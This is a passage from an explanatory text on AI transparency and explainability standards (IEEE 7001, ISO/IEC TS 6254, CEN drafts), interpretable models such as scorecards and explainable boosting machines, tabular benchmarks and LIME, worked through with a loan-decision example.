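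The loan applicant therefore falls under the general public, whose levels were designed with bystanders in mind. She could learn from them that software scored her application and what data it used, but not why the lender declined her. The lawyers' levels might help her, but only once there is a dispute. She has the most at stake in the decision, yet she would be entitled to less explanation than the loan officer. This may be because the standard originated in vehicles and robotics, where the people a machine can harm are usually near it.

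The working group intended IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" for more specific standards, and one for lending could add affected people as a sixth group. IEEE's record shows no active projects from the working group, however. Meanwhile, the lender can simply treat applicants as users in its specification, which might look like this:

| Group | Level | What the lender provides | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
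| Users: loan officers | 1 and 4 | A manual that includes the 20% cut-off, and a screen for trying out changed facts | Officers have to notice wrong inputs and answer questions |
| Users: applicants | 3 and 4 | The facts behind the decision, and the changes that would have reversed it | Applicants bear the cost of a wrong refusal and never see the screen |
| General public | 2 | A notice that software scores applications, and a list of the data it uses and keeps | Nobody can correct a payment record without knowing that the lender has it |
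| Safety certifiers | 3 | A description of the model, its test results and a working copy | Finding out whether short employment acts as a proxy for age takes many trial cases |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A dated log of the inputs, model version, prediction and decision, in a standard format | A clerk's error in the payment record may leave no other trace |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certification, a risk assessment, governance procedures and a record of who approved the model and the cut-off | A court will ask who answers for the decision |

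The applicants' row has the largest consequences. A loan officer can answer both questions by reading the eight-row table. With an opaque model, "what if" is still easy to answer, but answering "why" honestly requires a post-hoc explanation and some evidence that it is faithful to the model. A lender that writes this row before choosing a model has a reason to prefer one that people can read.

The specification leaves out level 4 for investigators because they can rerun the decision and analyse the reasons later if the lender keeps every version of the model. A lender that rents its model can't count on this, since the provider may withdraw an old version. Such a lender needs either a contract that requires the provider to keep old versions available or a log of the reasons for each decision, recorded when the decision is made.

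Level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard. If the lender can't find one that suits loan decisions, it stays at level 2 however good its log is. It should then state that it meets level 2 and describe what else it records.

### How little compliance can mean

In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. The lender could write a manual for its loan officers, do nothing for anyone else and still claim compliance, even though the standard's stated principle is that people should always be able to understand why a system behaved as it did. In IEEE's scope statement for the published version, the requirements are also tied to individual levels, with no mention of an overall minimum. Anyone relying on a claim of compliance should read the conformance clause in the standard, which is free to access, and ask which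 level the system reaches for each group.

Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement that a system complies "misleading", and want the claim to list the level reached for each group. An ethical risk assessment should guide the choice of levels, because they depend on the harm the system could do if it failed. The minimum may be adequate for a harmless system with a narrow use, but a safety-critical one would generally need much more.

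This is good advice for anyone using the standard honestly. But an advertisement is unlikely to mention four zeros, and a company that assesses its own risks, as nextVac does, has an interest in finding them small. A buyer or regulator can avoid both problems by specifying the levels in the contract or rule, for example "applicants 3 and 4, investigators 3", instead of asking for compliance with IEEE 7001.

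*IEEE P7001* concedes that several of the higher levels called for techniques that were not ready to use, such as those for answering non-experts' "why" and "what if" questions and for the more demanding checks on systems that learn. Yet the August 2021 draft of the standard, as quoted in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), judged all the levels "technically feasible". *Mind The Gap* reports that the parts it used did not change significantly when IEEE published the standard. The draft also defined level 5 for users, which *IEEE P7001* had left undefined only a month earlier. The research can hardly have caught up in a month, so "feasible" probably means that someone could build the feature for some systems, not that every developer could add it to any model.

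Since then, language models have made it easy to produce a fluent but possibly false answer to almost any "why" question. Winfield and colleagues say the assessor determines whether the required property is demonstrably present. This test will catch a lender with no explanation function, but it is less likely to catch one whose function always gives short employment as the reason, whatever the real reason. Such a system should fail because the definition of transparency excludes false information, but the assessor needs a separate test of faithfulness to discover that the explanations are false.

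Winfield and colleagues argue that systems that learn should be assessed even if they can't reach the upper levels, because a low score exposes a gap. This is reasonable, since a lender that reports level 0 for "why" answers gives its customers more useful information than one that merely describes its model as transparent.

IEEE 7001's method is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (2026) argues that no single standard can serve generative AI, because its uses, users and settings are practically unlimited. IEEE 7001 partly allows for this by setting different levels for different groups. But choosing a level depends on knowing the risk, and a chatbot's provider doesn't know whether someone will use it to write a birthday card or to assess a loan. The deployer is usually better placed to write the specification. For the general public, level 1 requires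 only telling people when AI is involved. The 2026 paper found that one in three policymakers prioritized this disclosure, compared with 13–15% of builders and end users.

### Use since 2022

There appears to be no published assessment of a commercial product under IEEE 7001. Companies may have used the standard privately, but the documented uses are in research. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents the standard as a complement to the association's ethics certification work. That work includes CertifAIEd, a programme that covers transparency among other things. A buyer who sees a CertifAIEd mark should still ask which IEEE 7001 levels the system reaches.

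Schor and colleagues asked the people who would have to apply the user levels what they thought of them. In late 2021, shortly before the standard was published, they gave designers of algorithmic systems an online questionnaire and then held interviews about the draft's definitions, scenarios and recommendations. "Designers" included developers, operators and people who buy systems for organisations. The participants considered transparency important but difficult and welcomed help with it, but many did not find the recommendations particularly appropriate. The study covered only the levels for users, so designers may think better of the more concrete logging requirements.

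The clearest documented application of IEEE 7001 is a laboratory experiment reported in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* (Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024). In it, 146 people shopped for a drill and a bottle of mould remover in a mock hardware store with a robot assistant. In one of the five conditions, the researchers used the standard to design the robot's behaviour towards non-expert users and bystanders. This robot volunteered facts about the drills and its use of personal data, gestured as it spoke, and announced that it was about to open its hand to release the bottle. Signs around the store gave further explanations. One of the experimenters, Oskar von Stryk, also co-wrote the standard with Winfield and colleagues.

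Everyone in the transparency condition and 77% of people in the neutral condition agreed to open a customer account, which meant giving the robot personal details. Each condition had only about 20 people, so the difference is about five people. The transparent robot also asked for the customer's name more sympathetically, so the extra information may not have been what persuaded them. The robot didn't explain any decisions of its own, because a hidden operator was choosing its lines from a prepared script.

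## How later standards define explainability

A buyer can use IEEE 7001 to require that a system explain why it did something. Sellers also call whole systems explainable, but the standard has no test for when they may do so. In February 2021, ten months before it approved IEEE 7001, IEEE authorised a separate project, P2976, to write such a test.

### P2976 and the label "explainable"

IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), the project request for P2976, notes that many products were claimed to be explainable AI (XAI) although no standard existed for classifying them. P2976 would set mandatory and optional requirements for two classes, "partially explainable" and "fully or strongly explainable", and express them in XML, which software can read. The group of about 20 people planned to put a draft to a vote in January 2024 and finish in July. Its authorisation ran until the end of 2025.

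The working group did not finish in time. On 4 November 2025, eight weeks before the authorisation expired, IEEE approved the project again under a new title, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The scope is almost unchanged but no longer includes XML. In June 2026, IEEE still listed P2976 as an active project, with no approved standard. A supplier who advertises a "fully explainable" model therefore has no IEEE requirements to support the phrase, and a buyer should ask what the supplier means by it.

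Two classes may also be too few, because explainability depends on the audience. The eight-row loan table is fully explainable to a loan officer who has it, but not at all to an applicant who never sees it. IEEE 7001 gives each audience its own scale. The 2021 request for P2976 lists developers and "all end users" as stakeholders, which leaves out applicants who don't use the system themselves.

IEEE already certifies products for ethics through its CertifAIEd programme. An authorised assessor checks evidence supplied by the organisation about the system and how it is run against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A certificate can confirm that a lender's disclosures and procedures meet these criteria, but it doesn't establish that anyone can understand the lender's model.

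### Documents an engineer can use now

IEEE approved a guide on explainability, IEEE 2894, in February 2024. According to IEEE (2024), it defines explainable AI, matches types of method to the situations they suit, and covers how to evaluate their performance. An engineer can use it to choose a method, but a supplier who claims to "comply with IEEE 2894" has promised very little, because IEEE guides offer suggestions and set no requirements.

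ISO and IEC published TS 6254, their technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. Its draft supplied some of the terms used earlier. The two organisations often use technical specifications for subjects that are still developing. The final draft, from March 2025, begins with who wants an explanation and why. For example, a developer may be looking for a bug, while a user is deciding how far to rely on the system. The engineer then specifies how expert the audience is, whether they want to understand one decision or the whole model, and how complete and deep the explanation should be. The explanation can take the form of numbers, pictures, text, examples or an interactive tool.

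The draft sorts the methods into four families. Empirical analysis studies the system's behaviour, for instance by removing a component and seeing what changes. Post-hoc methods analyse the trained model. The other two affect the design: engineers can build in components that people can read, or have the system produce a rationale along with its answer. A lender would probably give the declined applicant a short text about one decision, but it would need to give a regulator looking for age discrimination something that covers the whole model.

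An annex to TS 6254 lists ways explanations can go wrong, including confirmation bias, information overload and explanations that are too persuasive. But TS 6254 doesn't set a minimum standard that explanations must meet. When it was published, the British standards body BSI said it offers a framework for "ensuring decisions can be clearly and meaningfully explained to those impacted". That overstates what it can do, since a catalogue of methods can help a lender explain its decisions but can't ensure that it does.

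ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, is more like a checklist. CEN's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is the European edition, with identical text, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It arranges the information that an organisation might disclose on four levels:

| Level | Examples of what to disclose | What the lender might write |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Effects on society, consumers, workers and the environment | Who loses access to credit if the model is wrong |
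| System | Intended and precluded uses, limitations, logging, test results | "For personal loans only; not for business loans" |
| Model | Type of technology, inputs, how the developers built it, computing costs | "Three yes/no facts; predicts the chance of default" |
| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | Which years of old loans it contains, and who is missing from them |

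The taxonomy gives buyers and suppliers a shared vocabulary, which is useful in a contract. It doesn't specify how much of the listed information a given lender must disclose, or to whom. None of its headings covers the reasons for an individual decision, so a lender could complete every heading and still be unable to tell an applicant why it declined her.

### Four definitions and three lenders

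The standards bodies also mean different things by "explainability". Suppose three lenders decline the same applicant, who has high debt, a recent missed payment and a short employment history.

The first uses the eight-row table. Its analysts can read the table, but the applicant gets a letter that says only "declined".

The second uses a neural network that nobody can follow, although it returns the same eight predictions. The lender reruns the network with only the missed payment removed and truthfully tells the applicant that it would then have approved the loan.

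The third uses the same network but tells her that the repayments would take more than a third of her income, the limit in its lending manual. This is true, and a loan officer could have refused her for that reason, but the network never received her income.

The table below applies four definitions to them. The definition from TR 29119-11, an ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems, is as quoted in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

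| Explainability means | Readable table, no reason given | Opaque network, true reason | Opaque network, unrelated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 2022: information about a system's specific decisions | Unclear: the analysts have it, and the definition names no recipient | Yes | No: the reason concerns the manual, not the network's decision |
| IEEE 7001, 2021 draft: the part of transparency that non-experts can access | No | Yes | No: the information has to be honest and relevant to the causes |
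| ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025 draft: a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour | Yes for analysts, no for applicants | Yes | Arguably yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11: "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result" | High | Low | Low |

Of the first two lenders, the one with the readable model does well under TR 29119-11 and fails under IEEE 7001, while the one with the opaque network does the reverse. The results differ because TR 29119-11 concerns how well people understand the mechanism, and IEEE 7001 concerns what information reaches people outside the organization. A contract that requires "an explainable system" without defining the term lets each supplier choose the definition that suits its product.

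Standards also define "transparency" differently. VDE quotes TR 29119-11 as defining it by how accessible the algorithm and data are, so a lender that published its network's weights and training data would count as highly transparent. Under IEEE 7001's draft definition, publishing them would not count as transparency to applicants.

The "arguably yes" for the third lender comes from a distinction in the ISO/IEC TS 6254 draft, which allows an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system when it made the decision. A justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision", with no assumption about which causes affected the system. The income rule is enough to choose refusal, so it seems to qualify as a justification although it played no part in the refusal. The ACM would call it an after-the-fact rationalisation.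 A buyer who cites TS 6254 can exclude such explanations by asking for rationales only.

The same draft uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how closely the decisions an explanation leads to match the system's own, which helps to expose bad explanations. If the letter that gave short employment as the reason had stated the real rule, the lender would decline everyone with short employment and approve everyone else. That matches only four of the eight rows in the loan table, while "high debt together with a recent missed payment" matches all eight. Short employment never changes a decision in the table, though it always raises the predicted risk. The draft defines a "factor" as something that can affect the chosen decision, so on a strict reading short employment isn't a factor.

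Behavioural accuracy also has limits. The third lender's income rule might match most of the network's decisions simply because people with low incomes often have high debts.

### How far the documents disagree

The disagreement goes well beyond these four definitions. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents from 2019 to 2024, including the EU's AI Act, IEEE 7000 (a standard on ethics in system design) and ISO/IEC 22989 (the vocabulary from which TS 6254 takes many of its terms). They marked each document "yes", "no" or "unclear" on 24 criteria, such as whether it ties transparency to training data.

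No two documents defined transparency in fully compatible ways. Six of the seven tied it to explaining particular outputs. The exception was IEEE 7000, which isn't specific to AI. Under all seven, transparency should depend on the audience, but the audiences differed. Only four documents explicitly included testers or auditors, and only two included regulators. Only the AI Act covered in any detail what happens when one company builds a general-purpose model and another builds a product on it. This gap in the other six is a problem for a lender that buys its model.

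Every document except ISO/IEC 22989 explicitly identified non-users affected by a system as an audience for transparency. The TS 6254 draft covers them too, since the stakeholders whose objectives it discusses include the "AI subject", who is the applicant in the loan example.

The comparison was a pilot study. A German standardisation group chose the documents, and the ratings involved judgement, although at least two people analysed each document and at least five settled any dispute. The study was done too early to include TS 6254 or ISO/IEC 12792. The many "unclear" ratings are still informative, because a supplier trying to comply would meet the same ambiguities that seven specialists found on close reading.

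Four of those specialists have since worked on a more practical text. *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements as a German specification, DIN SPEC 91528. DIN, the German standards institute, offers the 78-page document free in English, whereas TS 6254 costs 204 Swiss francs.

### The European drafts

The standards with the most legal weight will be those that support the AI Act. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, is writing these standards, and three of its drafts share the number 18229 and the title "AI trustworthiness framework".

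The contents of the parts have changed, so older commentary can mislead. In February 2026, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By March, the Serbian standards institute (ISS) had registered a Part 3 on "transparency and human oversight" (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). There are now separate parts for logging, for accuracy and robustness, and for transparency and human oversight.

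| Draft | Subject | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Went to enquiry on 28 May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Still a draft in November 2026; no enquiry appears to have opened |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In enquiry from summer 2026; German comments closed on 7 October |

An enquiry is the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft.

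Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is the most concrete, requiring that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An event can include an expected change that fails to happen, such as a correction to an applicant's payment record that never arrives. The provider must base the level of traceability on the harm the system could do. If that harm would be irreversible, the logs must last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause.

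Traceability has a narrow purpose here, though. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was the version placed on the market and that it ran within its intended purpose. For the declined loan, they could show that the right version of the model processed a personal loan application, but they would not have to show why the answer was 45%.

That question fits better in Part 2, the least advanced of the three. Its published scope, in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers planned requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Part 2 supports the AI Act's duty to let deployers interpret a system's output, so it may help the loan officer more than the applicant.

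Part 3 concerns the people who supervise a system. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the dates of the German enquiry, and BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British draft, from 30 July.

The enquiry drafts may change less than usual before publication, so engineers have good reason to take them seriously. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the final vote. This saves time, but comments from the enquiry are held until the next edition, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

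A negative vote need not cause a long delay either. A related draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. In October, the European Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited the finished version, making it the first standard cited there under the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

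## Choosing a model that people can read

None of the standards described so far requires a lender to use a model that its staff can understand. An engineer can choose an interpretable model or add post-hoc explanations to an opaque one. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether a separate explanation matches it. The usual objection is that interpretable models predict less well, but how far that is true depends heavily on the data.

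### Scorecards, trees and additive models

A scorecard gives points for certain facts, adds them up and converts the total into a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a five-line scorecard for predicting whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. A person aged 18 to 24 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2 points, which means a risk of 73.1%. A judge can do the sum on paper, see that the scorecard ignores how serious the latest crime was, and allow for that herself.

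An algorithm chose the scorecard's lines and points from data, though the scorecard looks handmade. The algorithm searched for whole-number point values between −10 and 10 that fitted past cases well, with a penalty for each line used. A higher penalty gives a shorter scorecard that fits the data less closely.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Two questions are enough to reproduce all eight decisions in the loan table. The first is whether the applicant has high debt. If she doesn't, she is approved. If she does, the second question is whether she has recently missed a payment, and she is declined if she has and approved if she hasn't. Anyone can trace the path for one applicant and see that the tree doesn't use how long she has been in her job. The tree's probabilities are cruder than its decisions, because everyone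 with high debt and a missed payment gets the same figure, somewhere between 40% and 45%.

A generalised additive model adds up one contribution from each input, and each contribution can follow a curve. A linear model of credit risk has to add the same amount of risk for every extra £1,000 of debt, whereas an additive model can add almost none up to £10,000 and a great deal above that. An engineer can print one graph per input and look for shapes that make no sense. If the risk from a missed payment falls to zero after exactly six years, for example, that may only be because the credit agency deletes its records then, and the engineer can correct for it before the model is used to approve loans.

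Microsoft Research developed the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model built from very small decision trees. Training cycles through the inputs, fitting a small tree to each one that uses only that input and slightly reduces the remaining error. After many rounds, the trees for each input add up to a single curve. Because the prediction is a sum of these contributions, an EBM gives exact explanations of individual predictions, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out.

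### What an additive loan model gets wrong

In the loan example, high debt alone adds 5 percentage points to the base of 5%, a missed payment adds 10 and short employment adds 5. A model that only adds these effects predicts 25% for the applicant instead of 45%, and the lender still declines her. But for someone with only high debt and a missed payment, the additive model predicts 20% instead of 40%, so the lender approves a person it would decline using the full model.

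Training would normally adjust the three effects together to reduce the overall error. If the old loans included equal numbers of all eight kinds of borrower, the additive model with the smallest squared error would start from 0% and add 15, 20 and 5 points.

| Facts true of the applicant | Full model | Separate effects added | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| A: high debt | 10% | 10% | 15% |
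| B: recent missed payment | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| C: short employment | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| A and B | 40% | 20% (wrongly approves) | 35% |
| A and C | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| B and C | 20% | 20% | 25% (wrongly declines) |
| A, B and C | 45% | 25% | 40% |

The fitted model is wrong by 5 points in every row, but it makes the right decision about the person with high debt and a missed payment. Its one wrong decision is now about someone with a missed payment and short employment, whom the lender refuses although the full model would approve her. So the better fit protects the lender at the expense of an applicant. (Additive models of yes/no outcomes usually add on another scale, called log-odds, and convert the total into a probability at the end. This changes the numbers but doesn't remove the problem.)

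The remedy is to add 20 points whenever high debt and a missed payment occur together. With that term, the model reproduces the whole table exactly, and a loan officer can still read it. EBMs can include such terms for pairs of inputs. They are less suited to effects that need three or more inputs at once, because FAST, the usual method for choosing the terms, considers only pairs, according to *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026).

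### The case for using readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and that explaining opaque ones is a poor substitute. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would itself be an interpretable model that could replace the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. This argument is convincing for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but less convincing for counterfactual explanations, because a lender can rerun even an opaque model with a missed payment removed and truthfully report the result.

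Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. COMPAS is an odd choice for this comparison, however, because experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if its owner published it. The comparison is good evidence that a secret model can be needlessly complicated, but it doesn't test the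 best opaque models.

A better test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and that an additive model won one of the prizes, although the organisers hadn't asked for that kind of model.

### Why an accurate readable model may exist

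Rudin expects this result elsewhere because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The "Rashomon set" contains every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

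*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the Rashomon effect to noise in the world. Two borrowers may have identical records, yet one repays while the other loses her job and defaults. A model that sees only those records can't predict both outcomes correctly. Much of the fine detail a complex model could learn from such data is due to chance, so a simpler model loses little accuracy by ignoring it.

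*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) puts the argument in mathematical form, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates it. The argument represents each model as a point, with similar models close together. If every complex model has a simpler one nearby, any sufficiently large region of good models must contain a simpler one, and a larger region contains more of them.

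The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which may fail for a particular dataset. A model that is simpler in the mathematical sense can still be unreadable to a loan officer. The argument also doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, and finding it can be a hard computing problem. Rudin claims only that such models "often" exist.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, before searching for a readable model. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set (the models with close to the best accuracy) is probably large and the search is worth the effort.

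Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, so one good scorecard might approve an applicant whom another declines. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But an applicant may reasonably ask why they picked the one that declined her, though a readable model at least lets her see what they chose.

### What the benchmarks show

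Several comparisons support Rudin's position. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. On the 40 datasets used in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the three most accurate methods were EBMs, LightGBM and XGBoost. The last two each combine many decision trees into an opaque model.

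The choice of readable model also affects accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested only interpretable models, on 216 datasets. EBMs and formulas found by automated search did best at predicting quantities. EBMs were only slightly ahead at yes/no predictions, and the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. The simplest models can do very badly. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost scored 0.94 out of 1, a decision tree 0.84 and logistic regression 0.48.

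The most useful figures for lenders come from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and tuned all but two of the models. The table gives each model's best result as AUC. For loans, AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random borrower who defaulted than to a random one who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

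| Dataset | EBM | Best model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.841 |
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Credit card default | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.745 |
| German credit | 0.790 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| Whether drivers accept a coupon | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.735 |

On the four credit datasets, the EBM is at most 0.006 behind. The largest of these gaps, on the German data, is well within the variation between test runs. On the coupon data it is 0.045 behind, and in predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section, its typical error is about 80% larger than the best model's.

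Engineers who applied the rule of thumb about running several methods would have had the right warning. On the HELOC data, even the linear model is within 0.015 of the best model, but on the coupon data it trails by 0.117.

The best reply to Rudin is that opaque models have improved a great deal since then. The new leaders are tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train once, mostly on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender would give such a network its records of past loans along with a new application, and get a prediction without further training. The network has no curves to print, and reproducing a decision requires the same network and the same loan records.

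*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the TabArena rankings from the autumn of 2026. The rankings use Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons.

| Model | Elo rating | Average reduction in error if the best model replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
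| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

TabPFN-3.5 should therefore beat an EBM on about 97% of datasets. Its developers' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives it almost the same rating. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a model that always lost by 0.001 would also have a very low rating. The last column is more informative, and it shows a substantial loss of 20.6% for the EBM. By the same measure, the EBM lost only about 1% to 3% on the four credit datasets in 2025.

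On average, the trade-off is real and has grown. But Rudin's claim was that it isn't inevitable, and on credit data in 2025 it was close to zero. The new averages don't show how much the foundation models gain on credit data, which may be too noisy for them to improve much. TabArena also leaves out data that change over time, as loan data do when the economy turns, so a lender can't assume that a model that leads on the benchmark will still lead in a recession.

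A lender can test whether an interpretable model predicts as well as an opaque one by training both on its older loans and comparing them on more recent ones. Rudin proposes two rules that rely on such comparisons. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It seems better to start with the weaker rule, because it doesn't require a regulator to decide what "equally well" means, and it produces the figures that a stronger rule would need.

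The extra computing is a poor reason to skip the comparison. Billa and colleagues found that models designed to be especially compact take significantly longer to train, but with default settings in Erickson and colleagues' tests, an EBM needed about 5 seconds per thousand rows, against 2 for LightGBM. Analysts who know the subject cost more, but their work can improve results enough to justify the expense. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results exposed errors in the data and led to much larger improvements.

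### Images and free text

All these models need columns that mean something, such as debt or months in a job. A pixel means nothing by itself, so even a short scorecard of pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images. It is also much more accurate on sound recordings.

For images, she proposes instead a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it was trained on. To identify a sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from, and the similarities actually determine the answer. But an opaque network still calculates each similarity, so a person can see that one bird's head was matched with another's, but not whether the match was based on shape, colour or light.

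Free text is sometimes easier to use in a readable model because people can turn it into columns. The New York data included written trouble tickets, and the most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful inputs that the team had constructed. A loan officer could read an applicant's letter and record whether the applicant disputes the missed payment. This doesn't help when the system itself has to write, as a chatbot does, because a scorecard can't compose a reply.

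### How a readable model becomes unreadable

An additive model with 20 inputs has 20 curves to check and 190 possible pairs of inputs. With 100 inputs, it has 4,950 possible pairs. A decision tree can have up to 64 end points with six levels of questions and 1,024 with ten. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels because larger ones are hard to interpret. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* that their 1,000 participants followed models less accurately as the number of calculation steps grew. An engineer can still look up any part of a very large additive model but can't keep the whole of it in mind.

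Benchmark results can hide some of this complexity. Erickson and colleagues normally average eight copies of a model, each trained on a different part of the data, and their highest scores often come from combining versions with different settings. A lender that wants one set of curves has to merge the copies or use a single one, and should measure the accuracy of that version.

A lender can keep explanations short by using a long list of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. Rudin suggests, for example, declining anyone with at least four bad past trades (credit accounts), or with a short credit history and at least one bad trade. Even if the lender has hundreds of such rules, it needs to show the applicant only one that applied to her to give a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. But if two rules applied and the lender mentions only one, she may fix that problem and be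 refused again, so the lender should list every rule that applied.

A short model can also be unreadable if its inputs are opaque. Suppose the lender buys a risk score from another company, whose neural network gives the applicant 45%. The lender's own model is a single rule that declines anyone who scores above 20%. She can read that rule and still not know why she scored 45%. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when one line of a scorecard is a bought credit score, or when a language model fills in the column that records whether a payment is in dispute. A specification that calls for an interpretable model therefore has to cover the inputs too, back to facts the applicant could recognise and correct.

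## Explaining one decision of an opaque model

Suppose the lender replaces the eight-row loan table with an opaque neural network that makes the same eight predictions. An engineer has to explain why the network predicted 45% when all three facts are true of the applicant.

The engineer would probably compute feature attributions with LIME, SHAP or a gradient method, or search for a counterfactual explanation. With a model this small, anyone can check the results by hand and see how much they depend on the engineer's choices.

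### LIME

A model can be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which is built on this idea. The engineer describes the case as a list of features that can be present or absent, such as facts about a borrower, words in a letter or patches of an image. LIME makes several thousand copies of the case, each with some features removed at random, and runs the opaque model on every copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, usually with a handful of inputs, and gives that model's coefficients as the explanation.

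The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A copy's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The method doesn't require access to the inside of the network. In 2016, explaining one prediction on a laptop took less than 3 seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

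The loan network has only eight possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them. If they all count equally, the result is the best additive fit from the previous section, which adds 15 points for high debt, 20 for the missed payment and 5 for short employment, for a total of 40% instead of 45%. If σ is very small, the fit in effect uses only the applicant and the three people who differ from her in one fact. It then starts from −15% and adds 25, 30 and 5 points for the same three facts. This is exact for those four people, but it gives a borrower with none of the facts a negative chance of default.

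The usual default for σ, according to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), is three-quarters of the square root of the number of inputs. With that default, and with D² as the number of facts changed, the shares are about 18, 23 and 5 points. Debt's share can therefore be anywhere between 15 and 25 points, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the applicant.

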